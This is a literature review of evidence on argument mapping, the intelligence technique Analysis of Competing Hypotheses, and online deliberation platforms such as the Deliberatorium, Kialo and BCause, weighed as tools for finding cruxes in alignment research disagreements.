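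The second row matters most for finding cruxes. After ten minutes with a map, the students did little better than the 6 out of 12 they would have averaged by guessing, so they could barely tell which side a statement was on. They were new to both the topic and the method, and experts would surely do better. Still, people can remember what is in the boxes without understanding how it bears on the conclusion.

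Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2015), in *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance*, later tested how well 81 students reasoned about questions without a certain answer. After a mapping course, students with little inclination towards critical thinking improved. Those with a strong inclination got worse, while the outline and untrained groups improved. The subgroups were small, so this could be a fluke, but alignment researchers are presumably more like the students who got worse, which makes this result more worrying for anyone who wants researchers to use maps.

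Two people looking for a double crux also have to work together, and maps have done little so far to help with that. Clearing House Unterricht's *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students' argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* summarises a 2014 analysis of students who argued in groups on computers. Maps had an effect of 0.17 on their arguing, which was not significant and came from only two studies. Scripts that told students who should speak and what to do next had an effect of 0.91 in five studies. Good instructions for a conversation may therefore help more than a map of it.

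### A better score is not a crux found

None of these studies shows that maps find cruxes. An LSAT question has a correct answer set in advance, and the student has no stake in the argument. A student could become much better at spotting a missing premise without getting better at identifying which premises their own opinions depend on.

The wider literature has the same gap. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, sorts them by the measures they used. Fifteen used achievement tests, nine used students' maps, seven used essays, and the rest used combinations that included surveys and interviews. None of these categories covers whether people who disagreed had found the source of their disagreement. The evidence is also weak. Of the 45 studies, 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants, and the review concludes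 that controlled validation "remains limited". Most research on argument visualisation has used students, though some trials have used intelligence analysts.

### Maps of an AI system's reasoning

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use AI, provides the cleanest recent comparison of formats. The researchers had a language model explain its answers to puzzles and showed the explanations to 204 people, either as an interactive argument map or as text with headings and bullet points. They generated both versions from the same map, so the content was the same. About half the participants had word puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The others had picture puzzles, which involved finding the pattern in a grid of shapes.

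Each person answered 15 puzzles, and after each one saw the model's reasoning and could change their answer. In five of the puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues wanted to measure *trust calibration*, which means accepting the model's reasoning when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

On the word puzzles, people with maps followed faulty reasoning 14 percentage points less often than people with text, and corrected the error 13 points more often. The benefit came entirely from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. Each person saw only four hard puzzles with faulty reasoning, so 20 points is slightly less than one puzzle per person. Across all the word puzzles, including those where the model was right, maps did not clearly improve calibration.

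Maps made people do worse on the picture puzzles. With maps, they rejected correct reasoning 19 points more often and corrected errors 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that maps suit chains of verbal inferences, but that having to translate shapes into statements drew people's attention away from the picture they needed to check.

People's opinions of the formats went the other way. Participants rated maps as more demanding and less satisfying than text on word puzzles, but more satisfying, engaging and helpful on picture puzzles. Each participant tried only one format, so this compares ratings from different people. One participant in the word-puzzle group complained that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic", though a map of bad reasoning arguably should be hard to follow. Researchers' reports that a map of their dispute was illuminating or tiresome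 are therefore not good evidence about whether it worked.

This is some of the best support for the mapping view, because it suggests a diagram can expose a faulty step that people would miss in equivalent text. On the word puzzles, the diagrams mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, which is more encouraging for researchers than the Galway result. But these puzzles have one right answer, and Wang and colleagues warn that real problems often involve ambiguity and conflicting values. Participants also didn't have to map arguments of their own.

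### Do independent mappers draw the same map?

In all these experiments, someone had already decided what a correct map or a correct answer looked like. In a real dispute, people first have to agree on the structure of the argument. Computational linguists have studied this kind of agreement because they need reliable examples for training software to analyse arguments.

Peldszus and Stede (2013), in *Ranking the annotators*, asked 26 undergraduates to diagram 23 short German texts. The students had about half an hour with a six-page guide. Each text had only five parts, all of them relevant to the argument. One runs roughly like this:

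1. Energy-saving bulbs contain a considerable amount of toxic material.
2. A typical one can contain up to five milligrams of mercury.
3. Shops should therefore stop selling them,
4. unless they are virtually unbreakable.
5. But they aren't.

Peldszus and Stede measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.38 for the full structure. Two students gave the same part of a text the same role and target 44% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Kappa was 0.46 for identifying which parts were co-premises.

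The students had particular trouble telling rebuttals from undercutting objections. When one student classed an opponent's objection as undercutting, another was three times as likely to call it a rebuttal as to agree. The fourth statement about bulbs shows why, since it could be a reason to keep selling them or a reason to doubt that their toxic contents justify a ban.

Some students were careless, and a few nearly always picked the first sentence as the main claim. Among the six who were best at finding the main claim, agreement on the full structure rose to a kappa of 0.69. Peldszus later reported in a dissertation that expert annotators reconstruct argument structure very reliably, so skill clearly helps, at least with texts like these.

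Ordinary writing is harder to map. Rocha, Trigo and colleagues (2022), in *Annotating Arguments in a Corpus of Opinion Articles*, trained four language graduates on a pilot set of articles and gave them a 45-page guide. The four then mapped 373 articles from a Portuguese newspaper, with three people mapping each one. They often disagreed about which words belonged to the argument, and their agreement score was 0.33 on a scale similar to kappa. Rocha and colleagues report considerable agreement, however, on some higher-level parts of the structure.

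The four mappers also differed greatly in how often they saw co-premises. One found 46 sets in 276 articles, and another found 294 in 262, more than six times as many per article. Rocha and colleagues think that unsure mappers tended to draw separate reasons because this doesn't require showing that the premises depend on each other.

A difference like this can create or remove a crux. Suppose a researcher supports interpretability because the tools work on today's models and because they are improving quickly. One mapper treats these as co-premises, so the case fails if progress stalls, while another treats them as separate reasons, so the case survives. The two mappers would advise a sceptic to attack different premises, and only the researcher can say which map is right. A newspaper article's author is usually out of reach, but most alignment researchers are willing to answer questions,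 so a mapmaker can show them the draft and ask.

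## Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Unlike students, who practise on short texts with known answers, intelligence analysts work with incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence. Their agencies have required many of them to use "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures, often built around a table or checklist, meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and reduce bias. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) traces this requirement to two failures: the September 11 attacks, and the false assessment before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that the country had weapons of mass destruction. The US Congress made the techniques compulsory in intelligence work in 2004, and Britain made similar reforms.

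A commission on the Iraq intelligence failure reported in 2005 that analysts had been too attached to their assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions, and that finished reports hid how much rested on inference. According to Lengbeyer's *Critical Thinking in the Intelligence Community*, the CIA responded with a 2009 handbook that told analysts to write down every premise, stated or unstated, but gave no practical advice on finding the unstated ones. At about that time, analysts received one or two weeks of training in critical thinking, compared with one or two years for a foreign language.

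The agencies adopted these techniques without much evidence that they worked. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that US agencies did not systematically evaluate them. RAND's pilot review of intelligence reports found that those using the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications. That is encouraging, but analysts can consider many outcomes and still favour the wrong one. They may also have chosen the techniques for questions that already called for broad analysis.

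### How an ACH table works

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best known of these techniques, and researchers have tested it more than most. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised it, and his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". An analyst using ACH lists rival hypotheses across the top of a table and items of evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.

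Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, give a small example. The police want to know whether a man suspected of painting graffiti is a gang member or a street artist. Their version of ACH gives more weight to evidence that the analyst considers reliable and relevant:

| Evidence | Gang member | Street artist |
|---|---|---|
| A background check finds that he is likely to be a street artist | Very inconsistent: −2 | Very consistent: 0 |
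| An informant of unknown reliability says he is a street artist | Inconsistent: −0.5 | Consistent: 0 |
| A completely reliable informant says he is a gang member | Very consistent: 0 | Very inconsistent: −4 |
| Total | −2.5 | −4 |

The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first in the table, and here that is "gang member". A probability calculation can give the same answer. Suppose the analyst takes the background check to mean a 75% chance that the man is a street artist, and thinks the two informants are right 55% and 95% of the time. The chance that he is a gang member is then about 84%. The table only ranks the hypotheses, so it doesn't show whether that chance is 84% or 55%.

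ACH scores consistent evidence as zero because Heuer thought that evidence could disprove a hypothesis but not confirm it. Mandel and colleagues show that this rule can favor a hypothesis with far less support. Suppose four items strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has almost no support and one mild objection. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so ACH ranks B higher. Mandel and colleagues also argue that the rule misapplies Karl Popper's ideas about science. One white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, but a single report rarely refutes a claim about what a particular government is doing.

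Another of their examples shows how a table can create a disagreement. Three analysts with the same five items of evidence agree that all five count mildly against A, and that three of the five count more strongly against B. All three score A at −5. ACH doesn't specify how strong an inconsistency must be to earn −2 instead of −1, so the first analyst scores B's three items at −2 each, the second scores them at −1 each, and the third uses −2 twice and −1 once. B's totals are therefore −6, −3 and −5, so the first analyst favours A, the second favours B, and the third gets a tie. (Mandel and colleagues reverse the first two verdicts, but this doesn't affect their point.) Someone comparing the tables would think the analysts disagreed about the hypotheses, when they differ only in how they use the scale.

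An argument map spells out the reasoning about a single claim, whereas a table in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) compares several hypotheses but reduces the reasoning about each item of evidence to one rating. Johansson therefore recommends using ACH first to choose a hypothesis, then mapping the case for it. Someone looking for a crux would probably want the map, because a rating may hide the premise that two people dispute.

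### The aluminium tubes

Lengbeyer, who teaches at the US Naval Academy, shows what a map can add by reconstructing an argument that many American analysts accepted in 2002. Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Their alloy, 7075-T6, and their precise dimensions made them suitable for centrifuges that enrich uranium, but not for conventional rockets. The analysts concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. As an indented list, the map runs roughly like this:

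- Main claim: Iraq has restarted its nuclear weapons programme.
  - Reason, in two parts: Iraq is trying to buy the tubes; it will use them for nuclear weapons (unstated).
    - Reason for the second part, in three parts: Iraq will use the tubes in centrifuges (unstated); the centrifuges will make highly enriched uranium; that uranium will go into weapons (unstated).
      - Reason to expect centrifuges, in four parts: the tubes suit centrifuges; they don't suit conventional rockets; they have no other likely use (unstated); Iraq will use them for what they suit (unstated).
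        - Reason they don't suit rockets: they are made of 7075-T6, which is unsuitable for rockets.
          - Objection: many countries, including Iraq, have made rockets from it.
        - Another reason they don't suit rockets: they are more precise than rockets require, and Iraq wouldn't ask for more precision than it needed (unstated).
          - Objection: Iraq had copied one of its rockets from an Italian model.

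The second objection matters because engineers who copy a design may keep its specifications without knowing which ones are necessary.

The original argument took three sentences and sounded convincing. The map shows that it also needed six unstated premises, including the assumption that the tubes had no third use. It also shows which claims lose their support when a premise fails. If both reasons for ruling out rockets are bad, nothing supports the claim that the tubes don't suit rockets. That claim is a co-premise in the case for centrifuges, so that case fails too, as does everything above it in the map. Lengbeyer's mapping software colours reasons green and objections red, so a supervisor can quickly spot a long green branch that nobody has challenged.

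Lengbeyer drew this map with hindsight, and its two most damaging objections come from the commission's 2005 report. A map drawn in 2002 would have had a place for the fact that Iraq used this alloy in rockets, but somebody would still have had to know that fact or find it out. Lengbeyer also knew which part of the argument had failed, so he knew where to add detail. He acknowledges that the same text could support other reasonable maps, and that a good map depends on the mapper's skill and background knowledge.

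The agencies had found this disagreement before the war without such a map. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, their joint assessment, recorded the Department of Energy's view that the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme. The department still agreed that Iraq was restarting the programme, so the premise that looks decisive on Lengbeyer's map wasn't a crux for the department. A map of one argument can't show what other reasons a person has for the same conclusion.

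### Trials of ACH

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, to two groups of 25. One group had half a day of ACH training and then used the method on a test problem. Analysts in the other group worked however they liked and had the training afterwards.

The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, was in each tribe. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are treated as independent, the correct probabilities are 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

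In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) later examined the same analysts' written work. Because both papers study the same trial, the second doesn't count as a replication. The table combines results from both.

| Measure | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability (random guessing: 0.33) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
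| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Final conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Karvetski and Mandel later summarised the trial as finding that ACH users were less coherent and marginally less accurate. The differences in the first two rows are in that direction, but neither was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference in error ran from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. The trial is good evidence against ACH having a large benefit on this kind of problem, but weak evidence that it does harm.

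The third row shows the best result for ACH and the one most relevant to cruxes. Analysts who used the method were much better at judging which evidence was informative, but this didn't help them reach better answers. In the other group, people who judged the evidence well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, while among ACH users the two skills were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues didn't expect this and recommend repeating the test. They suggest that ACH makes analysts think carefully about each item of evidence, then gives them a crude rule for combining the items.

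ACH also has no step for prior probabilities, which may explain why so few of its users took the tribes' sizes into account. The twelve characteristics alone slightly favour the Acanda, who are the least likely of the four tribes once population shares are included.

A supporter of ACH could object that most of these analysts didn't use it properly. Only five of the 25 followed the instruction to count just the inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides, which is arguably more sensible. Only one applied the scoring rule consistently. In the untrained group, 14 analysts drew a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side without being told to. The trial therefore compared ACH as beginners use it with methods that often resembled it. More practice might have helped, but an agency that offers half a day's training can expect its analysts to use ACH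 in much the same way.

The problem was also artificial, since real intelligence rarely arrives as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore used words to describe the evidence in six graffiti cases like the one above, which they gave to 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Participants first said what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "highly likely", so the researchers could check each person's later judgements against that person's own interpretation of the phrases.

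ACH didn't help on any of the measures. Across both groups, people's judgements favoured the same hypothesis as a calculation from their own probabilities about 65% of the time. When participants saw the same case again with the two hypotheses swapped, ACH users' probabilities shifted by an average of 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the others, a difference just short of significance. A report with a 50% chance of being true should have carried no weight, but it affected ACH users' scores about a third as much as a report that was certain to be true. These participants weren't analysts, but the result counts against the idea that ACH failed in the first trial only because the evidence was numerical.

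Whitesmith tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in 2019 with an intelligence scenario. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH did not reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in this test, or the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. An earlier trial by Lehner and colleagues, with only 24 people, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without analytic experience but not in those with it, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with.

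Research published in 2024 tested the table's layout separately. In one experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university read the same evidence in an ACH table, a table with the rows and columns swapped, or text. People who used the swapped table, which gave each hypothesis its own row, were less likely than those who read text to choose the answer that came from counting only supporting evidence. The usual ACH layout showed no such advantage. In the same research, 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets worked on problems in ACH tables without being asked to follow ACH's scoring rule. About two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, so most didn't show the bias that ACH is meant to correct.

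### Structure and group work

A technique can also help by getting people to work together. Heuer thought ACH could help colleagues understand their differences and make disputes less personal, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for this. In one small study they review, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every kind of group, and was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the study can't show whether the technique helped.

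The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had earlier paid for a project at the University of Melbourne to develop a mapping course for analysts. Lengbeyer took part in it. IARPA later funded a larger programme called CREATE, in which several university teams built online platforms for group reasoning. Groups using SWARM, from Melbourne, shared, discussed and rated draft reports. TRACE, from Syracuse University, offered analysts a flexible set of reasoning aids. BARD, from Monash University, was the closest to an argument map with numbers.

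BARD users build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box represents something uncertain and arrows show which boxes directly affect others. They supply probabilities for each box, and the software calculates how a piece of evidence should change the other probabilities. Groups of users follow the Delphi method, in which people first work alone, then see one another's answers and revise their own.

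Korb and colleagues tested the whole system in 2020 by randomly assigning 256 people to work alone or in teams. The 25 teams of six to nine members used BARD, while the 58 individuals used ordinary office software. Everyone had five weeks to solve three reasoning problems. The teams did much better on all three, with effect sizes between 1.4 and 2.2, far larger than the gains from most reasoning courses.

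We can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from the diagram, because the BARD users also had colleagues, training and report templates. The Monash researchers had tested networks and group work separately in two earlier experiments. In one, building networks improved the answers of individuals working alone by about 0.8 standard deviations. In the other, even brief Delphi-style exchanges improved the networks people drew by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. Structure and group work therefore both seem to help. But the Monash team had written the problems to test common mistakes about probability, which Bayesian networks are designed to prevent. The problems also had calculable answers, unlike the question of whether to fund interpretability before control.

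Groups can also improve accuracy without talking. In the trial with the four tribes, Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 1, which cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers reduced it to 0.09. Much of this gain was statistical, since averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, but only averaging the real analysts' answers improved the ranking of the tribes. An agency that just wants a better estimate could do this with little effort, but it would learn nothing about why its analysts disagreed, because averaging hides the differences that a search for cruxes is supposed to find.

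Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 20 students by Murukannaiah and colleagues that may be the closest thing to a test of maps against ACH. Some students used ordinary ACH. The others used a version that also asked for their conclusions, their underlying premises and critical questions about each argument. The second group stated their assumptions more explicitly, searched more thoroughly and reasoned in a more repeatable way. The study is small, but it supports a modest claim for mapping, that people write down more of their premises when a procedure asks for them.

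### Johansson's case against numbers in every box

BARD's results challenge Johansson's 2024 argument that analysts should keep calculations out of their maps. A map can contain established facts, value judgements and what she calls tentative judgements, such as "the missing item was probably stolen". These need different kinds of assessment. An analyst might check a fact against records, and judge a tentative claim partly by whether its source was competent, had access to the information and had a motive to mislead. If analysts give every box a probability, software can combine the probabilities and report, say, a 32% chance that the main claim is true, but Johansson questions how far anyone should trust the probabilities the analysts entered.

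Her argument is sound for value judgements but weaker for matters of fact. Whether a certain alloy suits rockets is a factual question, and an analyst in 2002 could have been 60% or 95% sure of the answer. The difference would have mattered a great deal. Words such as "probably" don't avoid the problem, because readers interpret them differently. Johansson herself cites work by Dhami and Mandel arguing that numbers can be as imprecise as the writer wants. An analyst could write "between 50% and 80%" beside a factual premise and leave the value judgements without numbers.

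Two people in a dispute may only need to assign probabilities to the few premises they seem to disagree about. This would avoid most of the false precision that worries Johansson and reveal when both people write "likely" but one means 55% and the other 90%.

### From tables to maps

The poor results for ACH are not direct evidence against argument maps, because many of ACH's faults come from its scoring rule, which maps don't have. A map keeps supporting evidence and can show that two reports depend on the same source, which ACH users tend to miss. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was made more obvious.

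Other problems could easily affect both. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that a technique with many steps can shift attention from the subject to the procedure, and that the best analysts lose the most when this happens. That is only a hypothesis, but it resembles the classroom result in which students already inclined to think critically got worse after a mapping course. People may also change the method to suit themselves, as most of the British analysts did. The trial with the tribes suggests that someone could learn from a map which premises matter most and still draw a poor conclusion from them.

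These trials measured accuracy, consistency and bias, but not whether a technique helps people find where they disagree. Johansson lists this among the main benefits of a map, and Heuer made a similar claim for ACH. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give pairs of analysts nearly identical files, with one important report altered in one analyst's copy so that the two would tend to reach different conclusions. Some pairs would draw maps, some would fill in ACH tables and others would talk for the same length of time. The researchers would know what had caused each disagreement, so they could count how many pairs found the cause.

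## Argument maps in policy deliberation

Two intelligence analysts who disagree usually both want the right answer. People arguing about a new power line may want different things, such as cheap electricity, an unspoilt view or a smaller bill for their own region, and some of them have reasons they would rather not give. Alignment researchers are in between because they share a broad aim but compete for money.

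An argument map could give people in such a dispute a tidier record of what everyone said, help them understand their opponents, or lead them to a different decision. The first is by far the easiest to show.

Germanwatch, an environmental group, mapped Germany's deadlocked debate over long-distance power lines to find out what really motivated the people involved and which of their reasons were "just pseudo-arguments" (Germanwatch 2022). A resident might object to a line on health grounds but mainly worry about the value of their house, in which case a good answer about health wouldn't change their mind. Mapmakers can have a side too. Germanwatch's presentation called grid expansion "necessary", although the debate was about whether it was. A control researcher who mapped the case for interpretability could easily do something similar.

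### Questions, positions and arguments

The design theorist Horst Rittel and his colleague Werner Kunz proposed the *issue-based information system* (IBIS) in 1970. They had in mind planning problems such as where a city should put a motorway. The parties to such a problem often disagree about what the problem is. One sees congestion and another sees a threat to a neighbourhood, and traffic engineers can't settle which of them is right. Kunz and Rittel therefore organised the discussion around questions. People answer a question with positions, and give arguments for and against each position. An invented map of the German dispute might begin like this:

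- Question: How should wind power from the north reach cities in the south?
  - Position: Build overhead lines.
    - For: They cost less than buried cables.
    - Against: They spoil the landscape.
      - Question: How much more should customers pay to protect a landscape?
  - Position: Bury the cables.
    - Against: Digging the trenches damages farmland.
  - Position: Generate more power in the south, so that the country needs fewer lines.

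Johansson would give each of these positions its own tree. An IBIS map puts them side by side under a question that all the parties can accept, even if they agree on little else. Any item can also lead to a new question. The question about customers' bills is mostly about values, and listing it separately makes it harder for either side to pass off its answer as a technical finding.

The IBIS format is much looser than the milk map's. An argument is a single statement for or against something, and nobody has to work out its co-premises or unstated premises. This makes an IBIS map quick to draw, but it won't show when two people reject the same argument for quite different reasons.

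Jeff Conklin, an American software researcher, turned IBIS into a way of running meetings, which he called *dialogue mapping*. A facilitator projects the map on a screen and adds to it while people talk. If somebody says "just bury the thing", the facilitator enters it as a position, asks which question it answers, and checks the wording with the speaker. When somebody repeats a point, the facilitator can show them where it already is on the map. The method depends on a facilitator who can listen, classify and write at the same time.

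A group at the utility company Southern California Edison used the method for about ten years, but this was unusual. *BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2023) says that mapping tools of this kind have "struggled to spread" because they are hard to use and lack room for more natural, narrative conversation. It also describes an "argumentative winter", in which people came to distrust argument software because it was hard to learn and few people joined in. Anastasiou and De Liddo were introducing a simpler tool of their own, so they had some reason to stress the faults of the old ones.

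### The Deliberatorium

Mark Klein, a researcher at MIT, worked with Luca Iandoli and others on the Deliberatorium, a system that didn't need a skilled facilitator to write everything down. Hundreds of people build one map online. Each post must make a single point, and its author has to put it on the right branch. A moderator then checks the post's label and position before other users can see, rate or edit it.

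Early trials used students, including about 220 at the University of Naples who discussed biofuels for three weeks. Results from such systems have generally been discouraging. *Reason Against the Machine* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2021), a review of large-scale online deliberation, describes a 2010 study in which the map needed heavy moderation and some of the discussion moved off the platform. In a 2016 study it also covers, mapping was harder to use than a forum and led to worse mutual understanding, although maps are supposed to help opponents understand each other. One likely reason is that people using a map reply to claims rather than to a person who can answer back and explain, as they would on a forum.

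*Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) describes a platform built by another team, who thought posting on the Deliberatorium was "counter-intuitive". Users of the new platform wrote ordinary forum posts and couldn't edit the map.

The most informative trial took place in Italy in 2012, with supporters of the Democratic Party, one of the country's largest. *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* (Calabretta, 2012) described it as the first evaluation of large-scale mapping to compare it systematically with a web forum. Participants discussed the electoral law, which was highly controversial at the time. Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) gives the fullest account. The researchers recruited 640 people, mainly through an online community of party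 supporters, and randomly divided them into four groups of 160 with a similar mix of backgrounds. Two groups used the Deliberatorium and two used a forum with a similar design. Over three weeks, 373 people logged in at least once and 194 posted something.

The table combines Participedia's figures with results from *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018), a later journal article on the trial.

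| Measure | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of moderation | 3 | 42 |
| Extra hours to turn the discussion into a map | 160 | – |
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | Less than half as many as the map | More than twice as many as the forum |
| Viewing and rating of other people's posts | Less | More |
| Users' opinion of how well they had collaborated | Better | Worse |

Most of the 42 hours came in the first week, while people were learning the format. The researchers spent the extra 160 hours recoding the forum discussion so that they could compare the two. An organiser who wanted a map would therefore have needed far fewer hours if the participants built it. An organiser who wanted only a summary could have skipped most of the recoding, and the forum would then have taken fewer hours.

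The map had more argument about each idea, but so few ideas that the forum may still have produced more arguments in total. Participedia concludes that maps are a poor choice for brainstorming in small groups and a better one for large groups, where ideas are plentiful and argument is hard to sustain. The debate between alignment agendas has plenty of ideas and people, so it is probably closer to the large-group case.

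Reports of the trial differ on how active people were. Calabretta (2014), in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, found that the format made no significant difference to activity or to whether people stayed, while Iandoli and colleagues found more activity on the forum and fewer "self-referential" arguments on the map. Together with the extra viewing and rating, the latter finding suggests that map users paid more attention to what others had written, but it doesn't show that they could state an opponent's case correctly. All the participants supported the same party, so they had less to misunderstand than real opponents would.

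Klein later tested whether a map makes people more polite. In a randomised trial, about 800 people discussed eight newspaper articles, on subjects such as parents who hesitate to vaccinate their children. Half used a forum and half used the Deliberatorium, both without moderators. Software that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1 gave the forum posts an average of 0.19 and the map posts 0.14. Posts above 0.3 were twice as common on the forum. The improvement was modest, and the group was fairly polite. Opponents might listen more readily when posts are less toxic, but the trial measured only tone.

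### The German climate engineering map

All these maps came from the participants, or from someone writing down what they said. Two philosophers instead reconstructed a whole policy debate from the published literature, for a report to the German research ministry. The debate was about *climate engineering*, large-scale technical projects to offset climate change by removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting sunlight. People disagreed about whether to research these technologies as well as whether to use them, which makes the map the closest precedent for mapping rival programmes of AI safety research.

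Betz and Cacean (2012), in *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering*, published a revised version of the study, which they had finished in spring 2011. Two opposed claims dominate their map: that researchers ought to start work on a given technology at once, and that nobody ought to work on it. The main argument for research has three co-premises:

1. It is desirable to have the technology ready for use at some future time.
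2. The side-effects of the research are negligible compared with probably having the technology ready in time.
3. There is no better way to have it ready in time than to start research now.

The chapter *The Detailed Structure of the Sub-debates* says that each of the three is necessary and that together they are sufficient, assuming the purpose of the research is to have the technology ready. It adds that this core of the debate was largely implicit, with people arguing about the parts, until the map set out the whole.

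Betz and Cacean then used the map to check what taking a position commits a person to. Anyone who accepts an argument must accept all its premises and its conclusion. A person who rejects it only has to say which premise they think is false, not why. To be coherent, they must also accept whatever follows from the claims they accept and reject every direct objection to those claims. A reader can start from a few core claims and follow these rules across the map.

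The chapter *Coherent Positions and their Logico-argumentative Implications* works through four invented positions. The table gives some of the results.

| Position | Must reject | Can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Develop ways to brighten clouds, because this is more efficient than cutting emissions | That cutting emissions takes priority | Whether brightening clouds might one day be the lesser evil |
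| Study the risks of fertilising the ocean, but don't use it | That it is desirable to have the technology ready | The particular reasons why using it would be wrong |
| Don't develop aerosols to reflect sunlight, because they shift risks to future generations and the world can't give informed consent | Every argument for developing them | Whether using them would be wrong |
| Develop machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, to meet a strict climate target | That using them would be wrong | Whether cutting emissions takes priority |

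The last column is as useful as the middle one for anyone looking for cruxes, because it lists questions that a person can ignore. For example, someone who wants to capture carbon from the air can ignore the argument about whether emission cuts come first. The chapter *The Macrostructure of the Overall Debate* notes that most participants accepted the priority of emission cuts, even though this claim mainly helps the critics. The claim is a crux for people who favour cloud brightening for its efficiency, but it doesn't divide most of the others.

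One person could probably hold both the second and third positions, even though one supports research and the other opposes it. One concerns the risks of fertilising the ocean, the other concerns the development of aerosols, and both put emission cuts first. Betz and Cacean could show this because their arguments leave the technology and the type of research blank, and a reader has to fill in both before taking a position. A map of alignment agendas could use blanks in the same way. "Interpretability should come first" might mean that researchers should use it to audit finished models, or to understand how training produces bad aims, and the objections to each would differ.

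The method can't always identify the crux. The opponent of aerosols who accepts the general principle behind the main argument for research must reject at least one of its three co-premises, but the map doesn't show which. Betz and Cacean picked the first for their illustration, but a real opponent might reject another, and a supporter would need to know which before replying. The positions were invented, so the study shows what people would have to deny, but not what they did deny or what would change their minds.

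Some of the disagreement also lay outside the stated arguments. Many arguments depended on side-effects, some certain, some probable and some merely possible. Betz and Cacean found that the participants never explicitly discussed how to weigh these against one another, although the weighing determined which arguments they would accept. This partly supports the view that the real dispute is about something the stated premises leave out. It also shows that a careful mapmaker can at least identify what is missing.

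The ministry had also commissioned reports on the scientific, social and legal aspects of climate engineering, and the experts merged all of them into a single assessment. In the argunet Blog's *Mapping the Climate Engineering Controversy* (2013), the mappers called mapping "very helpful in compiling assessment reports". They were judging their own method, but they were well placed to judge, and their view is good evidence that the map made the record tidier. It doesn't show that the map changed the ministry's decision. The record also went out of date quickly. Betz and Cacean counted 44 new articles on geoengineering in 2011 alone, and called their analysis preliminary.

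### Public platforms and AI drafts

Kialo, a public website launched in 2017, brought argument maps to a much wider audience. Users start with a thesis and add reasons for and against it, then reasons for and against those. They can also vote on how much each claim affects the one above it, which most maps don't record. These votes may not identify cruxes, because readers can think a claim matters to the argument even if their own view doesn't depend on it. Kialo's popularity shows that many people will write in short, separate claims without a facilitator. It is weak evidence that they understand their opponents better as a result, because the site attracts people who like arguing this way.

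BCause, developed at the Open University in Britain, was designed to keep some of this structure while feeling more like a chat. In its designers' 2023 experiment, 216 paid participants held discussions in groups of 18. Some groups used a plain stream of messages, like a WhatsApp chat. The others used versions that sorted posts into positions and arguments, and in two of these versions people were also asked how far they agreed with a position before they argued about it.

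Afterwards the participants answered twenty questions, including whether they could tell different people's claims apart and whether any of their initial assumptions had changed. None of the differences in their answers between versions was statistically significant. The more structured discussions averaged 3.4 to 4.3 links per point in the network of interactions, compared with 2.7 in the plain chat. Anastasiou and De Liddo take the extra links as a sign of less polarisation. Some of those links may come from the format, since an argument on a map has to attach to a position. People can also interact a great deal without coming closer to agreement.

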